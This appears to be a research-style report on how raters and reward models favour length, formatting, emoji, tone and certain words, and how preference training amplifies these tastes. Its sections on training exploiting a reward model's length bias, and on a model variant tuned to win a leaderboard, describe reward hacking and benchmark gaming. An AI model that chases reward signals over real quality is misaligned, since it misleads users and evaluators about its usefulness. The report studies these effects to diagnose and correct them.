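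Speakers of African American English and speakers of queer slang both relied more on the standard assistant and saw it more positively overall. The African American English speakers also preferred it and trusted it more. The queer slang speakers felt a stronger social presence from the assistant that used their slang, but this didn't make them rely on it more. That stronger social presence was the one clear benefit of matching in the experiment.

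The assistant in this experiment based its style on the group participants belonged to, not on anything they had typed. Many people who speak a dialect at home write standard English to a stranger or a search engine, and an assistant that mirrored their messages would reply in standard English. Participants may therefore have rejected the assistant because it presumed too much about them, which mirroring their own messages could avoid. They may also have associated standard English with competence, in which case even a perfect imitation of their dialect would lose some of their trust when they wanted help with facts.

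## What raters reward whoever is asking

The evidence that raters prefer certain styles in general is much better than the evidence that they prefer answers matching the user's style. Most of it comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. These voters favor long answers and, to a lesser extent, formatted and cheerful ones. Some other groups of raters favor formal language, and training on their ratings would discourage an assistant from answering casual users casually.

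### How the arena separates style from strength

A model can climb the arena's leaderboard by giving better answers or by presenting them more attractively. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group behind the site at the time, tries to separate the two. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model a strength β, and the log-odds that model A beats model B are β(A) − β(B). LMSYS added four terms for differences in style:

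log-odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here z₁ is the difference in length, and the other three are differences in the number of lists, headers and bold passages, which the arena counts in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting. Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how much a difference in that feature changes the odds. The regression fits the strengths and the style coefficients at the same time. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the regression attributes some of those wins to length and lowers its estimate of the model's strength.

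Each difference starts as a proportion, which for length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02, even though the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then normalizes the proportions so that the coefficients are comparable. In the usual form of normalization, z = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. The coefficients in August 2024 were:

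| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, one 400 tokens long and the other 200, the difference in length divided by the total is 200/600, or 0.33. If the standard deviation is also 0.33 (an invented figure), then z₁ = 1 and the log-odds equal the length coefficient, 0.249. The longer answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56%. An advantage of one standard deviation in lists would raise an answer's chances from 50% to only 50.8%.

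An effect of 6 percentage points is about as large as the strongest effects Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's data, where length wasn't among the features. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists also includes some of the effect of length.

Style control changed the rankings considerably. The models are now old, but the changes show how much presentation could matter:

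| Model | Rank overall | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, surprised people by ranking near the top. Controlling for length alone moved it to 8th overall, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 11th. If its rivals have similar scores, a model that formats nearly every answer heavily can gain several places from small coefficients. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked through the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used lists and line breaks distinctively and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Some of the gap between the two models therefore comes from refusals rather than formatting or ability,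 and LMSYS's regression has no term for refusals.

### Emoji and tone

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to the arena's regression in April 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. The researchers also ran a version without length or formatting:

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
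|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length still mattered far more than anything else. Emoji made almost no difference: a one-standard-deviation advantage would change an answer's chances from 50% to 49.9%. That is surprising, given how many of ChatGPT's replies contain them. Emoji could still help indirectly, because an answer full of them is more likely to count as very positive, and their effect would then appear in the coefficient for tone.

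The emoji coefficient also doesn't show whether people who use emoji like getting them in replies, because none of the features in the arena's regressions depends on how the user wrote. The coefficient could be near zero even if people prefer replies that match their own use of emoji.

A positive tone helped slightly and a neutral one hurt. The difference is much larger in the simple win rates, which don't account for answer length or model strength. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but the models that wrote them may also have been wordier or better.

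Very negative answers beat neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that people had asked the chatbot to roast them and were happy when it did. If so, the preferred tone depends on what the user asks for. This differs from matching the user's style, because someone can politely ask for a roast.

After the researchers controlled for emoji and tone as well as style, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

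### Forty traits

Software can count tokens and emoji, but formality and confidence require judgment. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used an AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare answers on 40 such traits. For each pair of answers and each trait, the annotator picks the answer with more of the trait, or declares a tie. The researchers then check how often the human rater chose the same answer. They measure the strength of a preference as

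strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. The other factor, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often the rater and the annotator agree and p_e is how often they would agree by luck, which is 0.5 here. Imagine 100 pairs, of which 65 have one answer with more structured formatting. If the rater chose that answer in 41 of the 65, then p_o is 0.63, κ is 0.26 and the strength is 0.17.

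Subtraction gives this number more quickly. In 100 comparisons, the rater chose the more formatted answer 41 times and the less formatted one 24 times, a difference of 17. So as long as raters don't declare ties, a strength of 0.17 is a margin of 17 percentage points.

Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024. These were the strongest preferences in each direction:

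| Voters favored answers that | Strength | Voters disfavored answers that | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| have more structured formatting | 0.17 | are more concise | −0.09 |
| are more verbose | 0.16 | have a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| are more factually correct | 0.11 | admit limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| provide more examples | 0.10 | refuse to answer | −0.05 |
| make more confident statements | 0.10 | end with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

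Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same kind of margin to measure raters' preference for agreement and found 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena. Formatting and verbosity seem to have about twice that effect, although the two studies used different samples and different AI graders.

Formatting ranks first in this table, but it hardly mattered in LMSYS's regression once length was included. The results are compatible because Feedback Forensics measures each trait separately. A more formatted answer is usually longer too, so a preference for length alone would raise the measured strength of both formatting and length. Length may also affect the result for factual correctness, since a correct answer may need more explanation. Gemini may also be wrong about which answer is more correct.

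### A taste for formality

Formal language isn't among the strongest preferences in the arena data, but it does appear in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 conversations that mixes prompts from several earlier collections. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each one. Findeis and colleagues split the human judgments into two sets of experts and two of non-experts, and found the largest differences between annotators on these five traits:

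| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Everyone preferred formal language, though the experts' preference was the weakest. Their scores were close enough to the non-experts' to suggest that hiring experts wouldn't remove the preference.

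If raters generally prefer formal answers, that preference works against matching a casual user's style. Let d now be the strength of their preference for formal answers, and m the strength of their preference for answers that match the user's style. When the user writes casually, the log-odds that a formal answer beats a casual one are d − m, so raters favor the casual answer only if m is larger than d.

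MultiPref's figures suggest how large m would have to be. If formality differed in 60% of the pairs (an invented figure), a strength of 0.12 would mean that the formal answer won 60% of those pairs, which is log-odds of about 0.41. With equal numbers of casual and formal users, d would also be about 0.41. In Anthropic's data, matching the user's style changed an answer's chances by less than 6 percentage points, so m there was probably below 0.24. If both estimates applied to the same raters, they would favor the formal answer even for a user who typed "omg". A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favor it too, though by a smaller margin than for a formal user.

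The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different datasets and the preference for formality may partly be a preference for longer answers. MultiPref's raters also hadn't written the prompts, so they may have picked a professional answer where the user would have enjoyed a casual one. People in PRISM rated answers to their own messages and also preferred more polite and less casual language, but Movva and colleagues found that voters in some other datasets like informality.

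GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preferences, or tied for the strongest, on all five traits. Findeis and colleagues suggest this may be because AI annotators follow simpler rules than people do. Another possible reason is that a language model labeled the traits, and its criteria for formality may resemble GPT-4 Turbo's. Either way, a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge could end up with a more formal assistant.

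Current models still differ in style. Findeis and colleagues used 500 prompts from the arena to compare GPT-4o with models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released over about a year. The model families became similar in how much they complimented the user but still differed in their use of bold and italics, and ChatGPT's style changed more over time than Claude's or Gemini's. When asked about the acronym HTTP, GPT-5.5 answered briefly, while Claude and Mistral models used more bold text and emoji. Developers evidently have aims besides satisfying the average voter, or they disagree about what that voter wants.

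### The Maverick that Meta sent to the arena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open model on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, the arena tested another version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta described it in its launch announcement as an experimental chat version, but people who tried the public model soon noticed that it wrote quite differently from the one in the arena.

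The arena responded in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog and dated to April 8 (Willison, 2025). The arena wrote that Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to optimize for human preference. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and announced changes to its policies.

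Findeis and colleagues used the published contests to compare the two versions. They gave the public model the same prompts and had their annotator compare its answers with the arena version's:

| The arena version's answers | Strength |
|---|---|
| are more verbose | 0.97 |
| use more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| have a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| engage more actively with the user | 0.95 |
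| use more personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| follow the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| use more formal language | −0.37 |
| are more concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.95 means the arena version was more enthusiastic in at least 95% of the pairs. The difference must therefore be mostly in default style, because a model that was enthusiastic only with enthusiastic users couldn't score that high unless nearly all arena users wrote enthusiastically.

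A developer guided by the arena's coefficients would try the extra length, formatting and enthusiasm. The lower formality fits Movva and colleagues' finding that arena voters like an informal tone, but MultiPref's raters preferred a more formal one. A developer who optimized for MultiPref might have produced an equally wordy but more formal model.

Meta could have arrived at this version by training on preferences, or by trying several versions and keeping the most popular one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the arena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the variant that won the most votes would favor the style voters like, even if none of the variants had been trained on votes.

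### Votes during ordinary chats

People visit the arena to compare models, and they may judge answers differently when they need help with something. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes during ordinary use. Registered users of the company's chat application talk to whichever model they like. Sometimes the application offers a comparison, which they can skip before seeing any answers. If they accept, they get two unlabeled answers, one from their current model and one from another model. The conversation then continues from the answer they prefer.

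These users also prefer longer answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also call a tie. In a regression much like LMSYS's, longer answers and richer formatting both made a win more likely.

Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from 1st to 4th and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. OpenAI's o3 often responded in plain text, without Markdown. It rose from 9th to 5th when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, but returned to 9th when Scale AI also controlled for length and loading time.

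About 60% of the users took part in three or fewer comparisons, and most prompts were everyday questions, small talk or requests to write something. Nearly 89% of the users had gone to college and their median age was 31, so the preference for long, formatted answers may not extend to people who read less easily.

Chatbot Arena, now a company called Arena, has also begun collecting votes during ordinary chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it started turning 10% of direct chats into comparisons in March 2026 and announced in May that these votes would count. Arena found that voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias to its regression.

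Style may partly explain the advantage for the same company. Users who have read several replies from Claude may find another Claude model's answer less jarring than ChatGPT's. A model may also do better when it continues a conversation that a closely related model began. Under either explanation, the assistant's earlier style would affect what people choose, as well as the user's style.

The changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, gives no new coefficients for length, formatting or tone, so the newest published ones appear to be from April 2025. Voters could have different tastes now, particularly if they have tired of long answers with emoji. Outsiders could check, because LMArena, as the company was then called, released its ranking code with an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard.

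### When style is part of quality

An answer's style is arguably part of its quality. Someone with dough on their hands can follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph. A longer answer about why bread didn't rise might include the test for dead yeast that a shorter one leaves out. LMSYS accepts the general point and writes that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

The objection is correct but incomplete, because whether to control for style depends on the purpose of the ranking. Someone choosing an assistant will read its answers with their formatting, so the uncontrolled ranking may be more useful to them. A researcher testing whether a new model understands more chemistry than the old one would want to control for style, so that the model doesn't rank higher for adding headings.

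How useful a style is depends on the task and the reader, but each coefficient averages over all tasks and readers. Headings may help in a comparison of mortgages but seem out of place in a reply to "omg my bread came out flat again 😭". Arena noticed that style had different effects on its search leaderboard, where models search the web, so in August 2025 it went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking there while it studied the difference. If a developer rewards formatting everywhere because it helps on average, the assistant will also use it where it doesn't help.

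### Why the coefficients are only correlations

A positive coefficient for length doesn't prove that voters like long answers, because something else about those answers may be winning the votes. Let c be the true effect of length, in log-odds per standard deviation. Let k be the effect of one unit of useful information, and suppose an answer contains r more units of it for every standard deviation of extra length. A regression that leaves out information will report a coefficient of approximately

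c + k × r

If c = 0, k = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.25, almost exactly what LMSYS found, even though voters wouldn't care about length. The true effect could also be larger than the coefficient. If long answers tend to contain filler that voters dislike, r is negative, and c must be above 0.25 to produce the same result.

The arena's regression removes part of this problem. It gives each model its own strength β, so if a model is both wordier and better than its rivals on average, the regression can attribute its being better to β. But if the same model writes long answers on subjects it handles well and short ones on subjects it handles badly, the regression will still attribute the difference in quality to length. Refusals are another likely source of error because they are usually short and voters dislike them. LMSYS acknowledges that length may be correlated with quality in ways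 its regression misses, and gives the example of a model writing out its reasoning to answer a reasoning question.

In the SEAL Showdown results, users were more likely to choose answers that took longer to load, even after the regression accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may unconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible. People presumably don't enjoy waiting, yet loading time has a positive coefficient, so a positive coefficient for headings is weak evidence that people enjoy headings.

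Controlled comparisons can show more because the researchers decide how the answers differ. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had models write deliberately flawed answers, then asked crowd-workers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This suggests that presentation can outweigh accuracy, at least when raters don't notice the errors or don't mind them. The comparison doesn't quite isolate length, because an answer that is too short also leaves things out.

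To isolate the effect of length, researchers could pad a complete answer with sentences that add nothing, then randomly assign people to compare it with either the original or a version whose extra sentences are useful. If people preferred the padded answer to the original, they would either like length itself or mistake it for substance. Formatting is easier to test, since software can remove headings and bold text without changing a word. LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and formatting in 2024. Running such trials on casual and formal versions of the same prompt would also show whether the preferred style changes with the user's style.

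## How training turns a slight preference into a habit

Most of raters' preferences are slight. A noticeably longer answer might win 56 comparisons in 100. Assistants' habits can be far more extreme, because training pushes the assistant towards higher scores rather than towards matching how often raters chose each style. If emoji raise the score slightly, they do so in every answer, so training pushes the assistant to use them every time.

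### The formula

An assistant trained only to maximize its reward could end up writing whatever text scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each message, training looks for the probabilities that maximize

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

The second average, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant has moved, and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) has to be the same for every possible answer. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from an answer where this quantity is low to one where it is high would improve the total. Rearranging gives

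new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation.

Suppose raters choose an answer with emoji over the same answer without them 55 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward difference of log(55/45), or about 0.2. If the starting model uses emoji in 10% of its answers, the odds of emoji are 1 to 9, and training multiplies those odds by exp(0.2/β):

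| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with emoji after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

These raters would pick the plain answer 45 times in 100, but an assistant trained with β = 0.05 gives it only 14 times in 100. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Developers can also train in rounds, starting each round from the model produced by the last. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore take emoji from 10% to 45% and then to 86%, with no change in the raters' taste.

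Training can make emoji more common even if the reward doesn't favor emoji themselves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes a result by Shapira and colleagues that, to a first approximation, a behavior becomes more common if the starting model's answers that show it score higher on average than those that don't. So if the answers with emoji also happen to be longer, a reward for length will make emoji more common too.

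All of this describes an ideal case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyzes the same kind of optimum, assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. Real training has neither, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### When the reward depends on the user

The same formula can produce mirroring, because it applies to each message separately. As before, let the reward difference be g = d + m × u, where u is +1 if the user writes with emoji and −1 if not. With β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 10% for everybody, three different rewards give these results:

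| Reward | Emoji rate, users with emoji | Emoji rate, users without |
|---|---|---|
| Favors emoji for everybody (d = 0.2, m = 0) | 45% | 45% |
| Favors emoji only for users who write with them (d = 0.1, m = 0.1) | 45% | 10% |
| Favors a match in both directions (d = 0, m = 0.2) | 45% | 1.5% |

When raters choose emoji 55 times in 100 for one group of users and have no preference for the other, the second reward produces 35 percentage points of mirroring.

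Real starting models already mirror to some extent, which makes the effect of training harder to interpret. Say the starting model uses emoji in 20% of its answers to users who write with them and 5% of its answers to others. A reward that favors emoji for everybody would raise these rates to 65% and 28% at β = 0.1, widening the gap from 15 points to 37. At β = 0.05 the rates would be 93% and 74%, a gap of only 19 points, and at β = 0.02 both would be close to 100%. The same reward can therefore seem to increase mirroring at one β and eliminate it at another. The ratio between the two groups' odds stays at 4.75 throughout, and under the formula it changes only if m isn't zero, so researchers who compare an assistant before and after preference training should compare odds as well as percentages.

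The experiments below all measured d, not m. They show that each step of the process can happen, but none rewarded an assistant for matching its user.

### From choices to scores

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined what preferred answers have in common. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares models' answers, the averages were 325 and 239 words. Both people and GPT-4 favored bold text, lists, exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure", though GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favored emoji, which fits the near-zero emoji coefficient in the arena's regression.

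The researchers then took answers containing a pattern, removed it, and had several automatic judges choose between the two versions. There were 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won, counting a tie as half a win:

| Judge | Bold | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 87% |
| Pairwise Llama 3 8B | 97% | 71% |
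| ArmoRM 8B | 98% | 55% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 78% | 28% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38% | 27% |
| FsfairX 8B | 96% | 15% |

Nearly all of the reward models give higher scores to responses with bold text, but some raise the score for emoji and others lower it. Two developers could start with the same model and end up with assistants that have opposite emoji habits, just by choosing different reward models.

A 97% win rate can come from a slight preference. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, and the win rate only counts which answer scores higher, not by how much. If raters choose the emoji version 55 times in 100, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores it 0.2 higher each time, so it wins every comparison. Some of the exaggeration therefore comes from replacing raters' varying choices with a fixed score.

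Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with a preference dataset from which they had removed every answer containing bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won:

| Share of biased pairs added | Bold wins | Lists win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
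| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Those were the only pairs that contained any lists, and the preference was the same in all of them. A few pairs with the same preference may therefore determine how a reward model scores a rare feature, such as slang.

Reward models can also favor features that people don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared four reward models with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs for each feature. On average, having more of a feature was slightly negatively correlated with people's choices (−0.12) and positively correlated with the reward models' choices (+0.36). Replacing people, whose choices vary,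 with a fixed score can't explain why the correlation changed from negative to positive.

The results varied a lot by feature, however. The models favored the list version 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. The models disagreed with the human majority far more often about jargon and vagueness, in over half the pairs. Yet in a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer had won just 54.4% of the time, almost the same slight preference as in the emoji example. A likely explanation is that answers with jargon often contain more expertise as well. The reward model gave credit for the jargon, while people who saw jargon added to an otherwise identical answer did not. The training data may also reflect language models' preferences, since it combines datasets labeled by humans or by language models, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025)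 note in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

### From scores to answers

To see whether an assistant picks up these biases, Zhang and colleagues trained one using a reward model to which they had deliberately given a taste for bold and lists. The starting model had learned only from example answers. The table shows the share of its answers that contained each pattern:

| Training | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
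| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The one-round and three-round versions used the same number of prompts. In a single round, the answers come from a starting model that hardly uses bold, so training has few bold answers to reward. Later rounds have more of them, and each penalizes changes from the previous round's model instead of the starting model. Under the formula, three rounds at β = 0.1 could raise bold from 0.4% to 26.9% with a reward difference of only about 0.15, equivalent to raters preferring bold 54% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the actual difference and their method doesn't reach the formula's optimum exactly.

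Training can increase length further than formatting because length has no natural maximum. Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve, and each extra standard deviation of length earns 0.25 of reward. The formula then moves the whole curve up by 0.25/β standard deviations, or 2.5 at β = 0.1. Only about one in 160 of the starting model's answers is as long as the new average. The reward model may have been trained on few answers of that length, which would make its scores for them less reliable.

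Wang and colleagues observed something similar with HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons. In its three English parts, the preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones. In the multilingual part, they were only 4% longer. The researchers trained one reward model on the English data and another on the multilingual data, then used each to train a copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Here are the results on WildBench, a set of realistic requests:

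| Average per answer | Before | With English reward model | With multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Bold passages | 5.7 | 25.3 | 5.7 |
| List items | 11.0 | 29.0 | 9.6 |

A preference for answers up to 19% longer led to answers about three and a half times as long. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the English-trained assistant added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues think training exploited the reward model's preference for length and made the answers far longer than those the reward model was trained on. They add that beginners may welcome the extra material, and that some of the raters may have been beginners.

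The reward models differed in how much length affected their choices. When both answers were concise, the English model picked the correct one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was verbose. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

The simple explanation fits headings and bold text less well. Raters in the multilingual part had the stronger relative preference for both. Their preferred answers had 3.6 times as many headings as the rejected ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.9 times in the English parts, yet the multilingual reward model hardly changed the assistant's formatting. The extra headings in the English case may have been a side effect of the extra length, as emoji would be in the earlier example. The comparison is also confounded because each assistant was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual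 one was trained in other languages but tested in English.

A developer might not notice the problem from the usual scores. GPT-4 Turbo, which tends to give wordy answers higher scores, rated the long-winded assistant 9.24 out of 10 on one benchmark, up from 8.29 before training.

### Words like "nuanced"

The same process may explain why assistants overuse certain words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the pretrained and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the pretrained version. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51 per million, though 0.6 per million means only one or two uses in the whole sample. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly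 more often than the pretrained version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. They generated many versions of each of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the overused words and one that had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4% were for the version with more of the overused words.

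That is a reward difference of about 0.1, smaller than in the emoji example, and several words together produced it. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, and a difference this small could do that to a single word on its own only with a very low β or several rounds of training. The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. In pairs where the wordier version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" now does. If so, people who rated answers before the word became notorious may have liked it more, but the experiment can't show that.

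It is also unclear which stage of training is responsible, because the two Llama versions differ in both imitation of example answers and preference training. Juzek and Ward say that no known evidence links imitation to overused words, but imitation alone gave Vicuna a recognizable assistant style, so it remains a plausible source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier findings that suggest both stages play a role. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Liu found that imitation preserved the variety of a model's answers, while direct preference optimisation reduced it. A model could therefore pick up a habit from the examples, and preference training could then make the alternatives rarer.

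### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of how a verbal habit began. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. This didn't especially alarm the company. By the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, mentions of the creatures had become much more common, and Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* quotes users who saw "goblin" in "almost every conversation".

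OpenAI found that "goblin" was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the difference came from its system prompt, which included an instruction to use playful language. The rest apparently came from training. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

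OpenAI had designed this reward to encourage a personality, and it happened to favor creatures. The case is good evidence of how a reward becomes a habit, but not of whether people enjoy goblins, because the reward wasn't shown to reflect any rater's choice.

The most important finding for mirroring is that the habit spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. If a word appears in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others (invented figures), a fivefold rise in both takes them to 5% and 0.05%. A reward applied to all answers would have much the same effect. The formula doesn't account for this spread because it treats each prompt separately. In practice, one network produces all the answers, so training that changes it for one prompt can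 change it for others.

The effects of a reward for mirroring could spread in the same way. Developers might reward emoji only in replies to users who write with them and still get an assistant that uses more emoji with everyone. Some spread seems likely, though how much would depend on how clearly the training distinguishes users who write with emoji from those who don't. Penalizing emoji in replies to the second group would help train the assistant to treat the two groups differently, but the Nerdy reward apparently had no comparable penalty.

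OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A playful answer that mentions a goblin gets a high reward, so the model writes more answers like it. Some of those answers become examples for later models to imitate, so the next model mentions goblins more often from the start. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's example answers and found many goblins and gremlins, then investigated further and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

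OpenAI's account is limited because the company investigated itself and gives relative increases without saying how common the words were originally. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures, and it doesn't measure how strongly the reward did so. The company also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would be the most direct test of the cause.

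### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to raise β. At β = 0.2, the emoji rate in the first example would rise only to 23%. But the penalty applies to every change, so a higher β would also limit improvements in accuracy or clarity.

A more targeted approach is to correct the reward. Some developers subtract a penalty for length from the score, which works well if the penalty matches the reward model's bias but makes answers too short if it is larger. Zhang and colleagues tested a version for formatting. Their reward model produces two scores that add up to the total. The training pushes the first to be uncorrelated with the amount of formatting and the second to absorb that correlation, so that developers can discard the second. They compared this with simply deleting every pair that contained bold or lists:

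| Method | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

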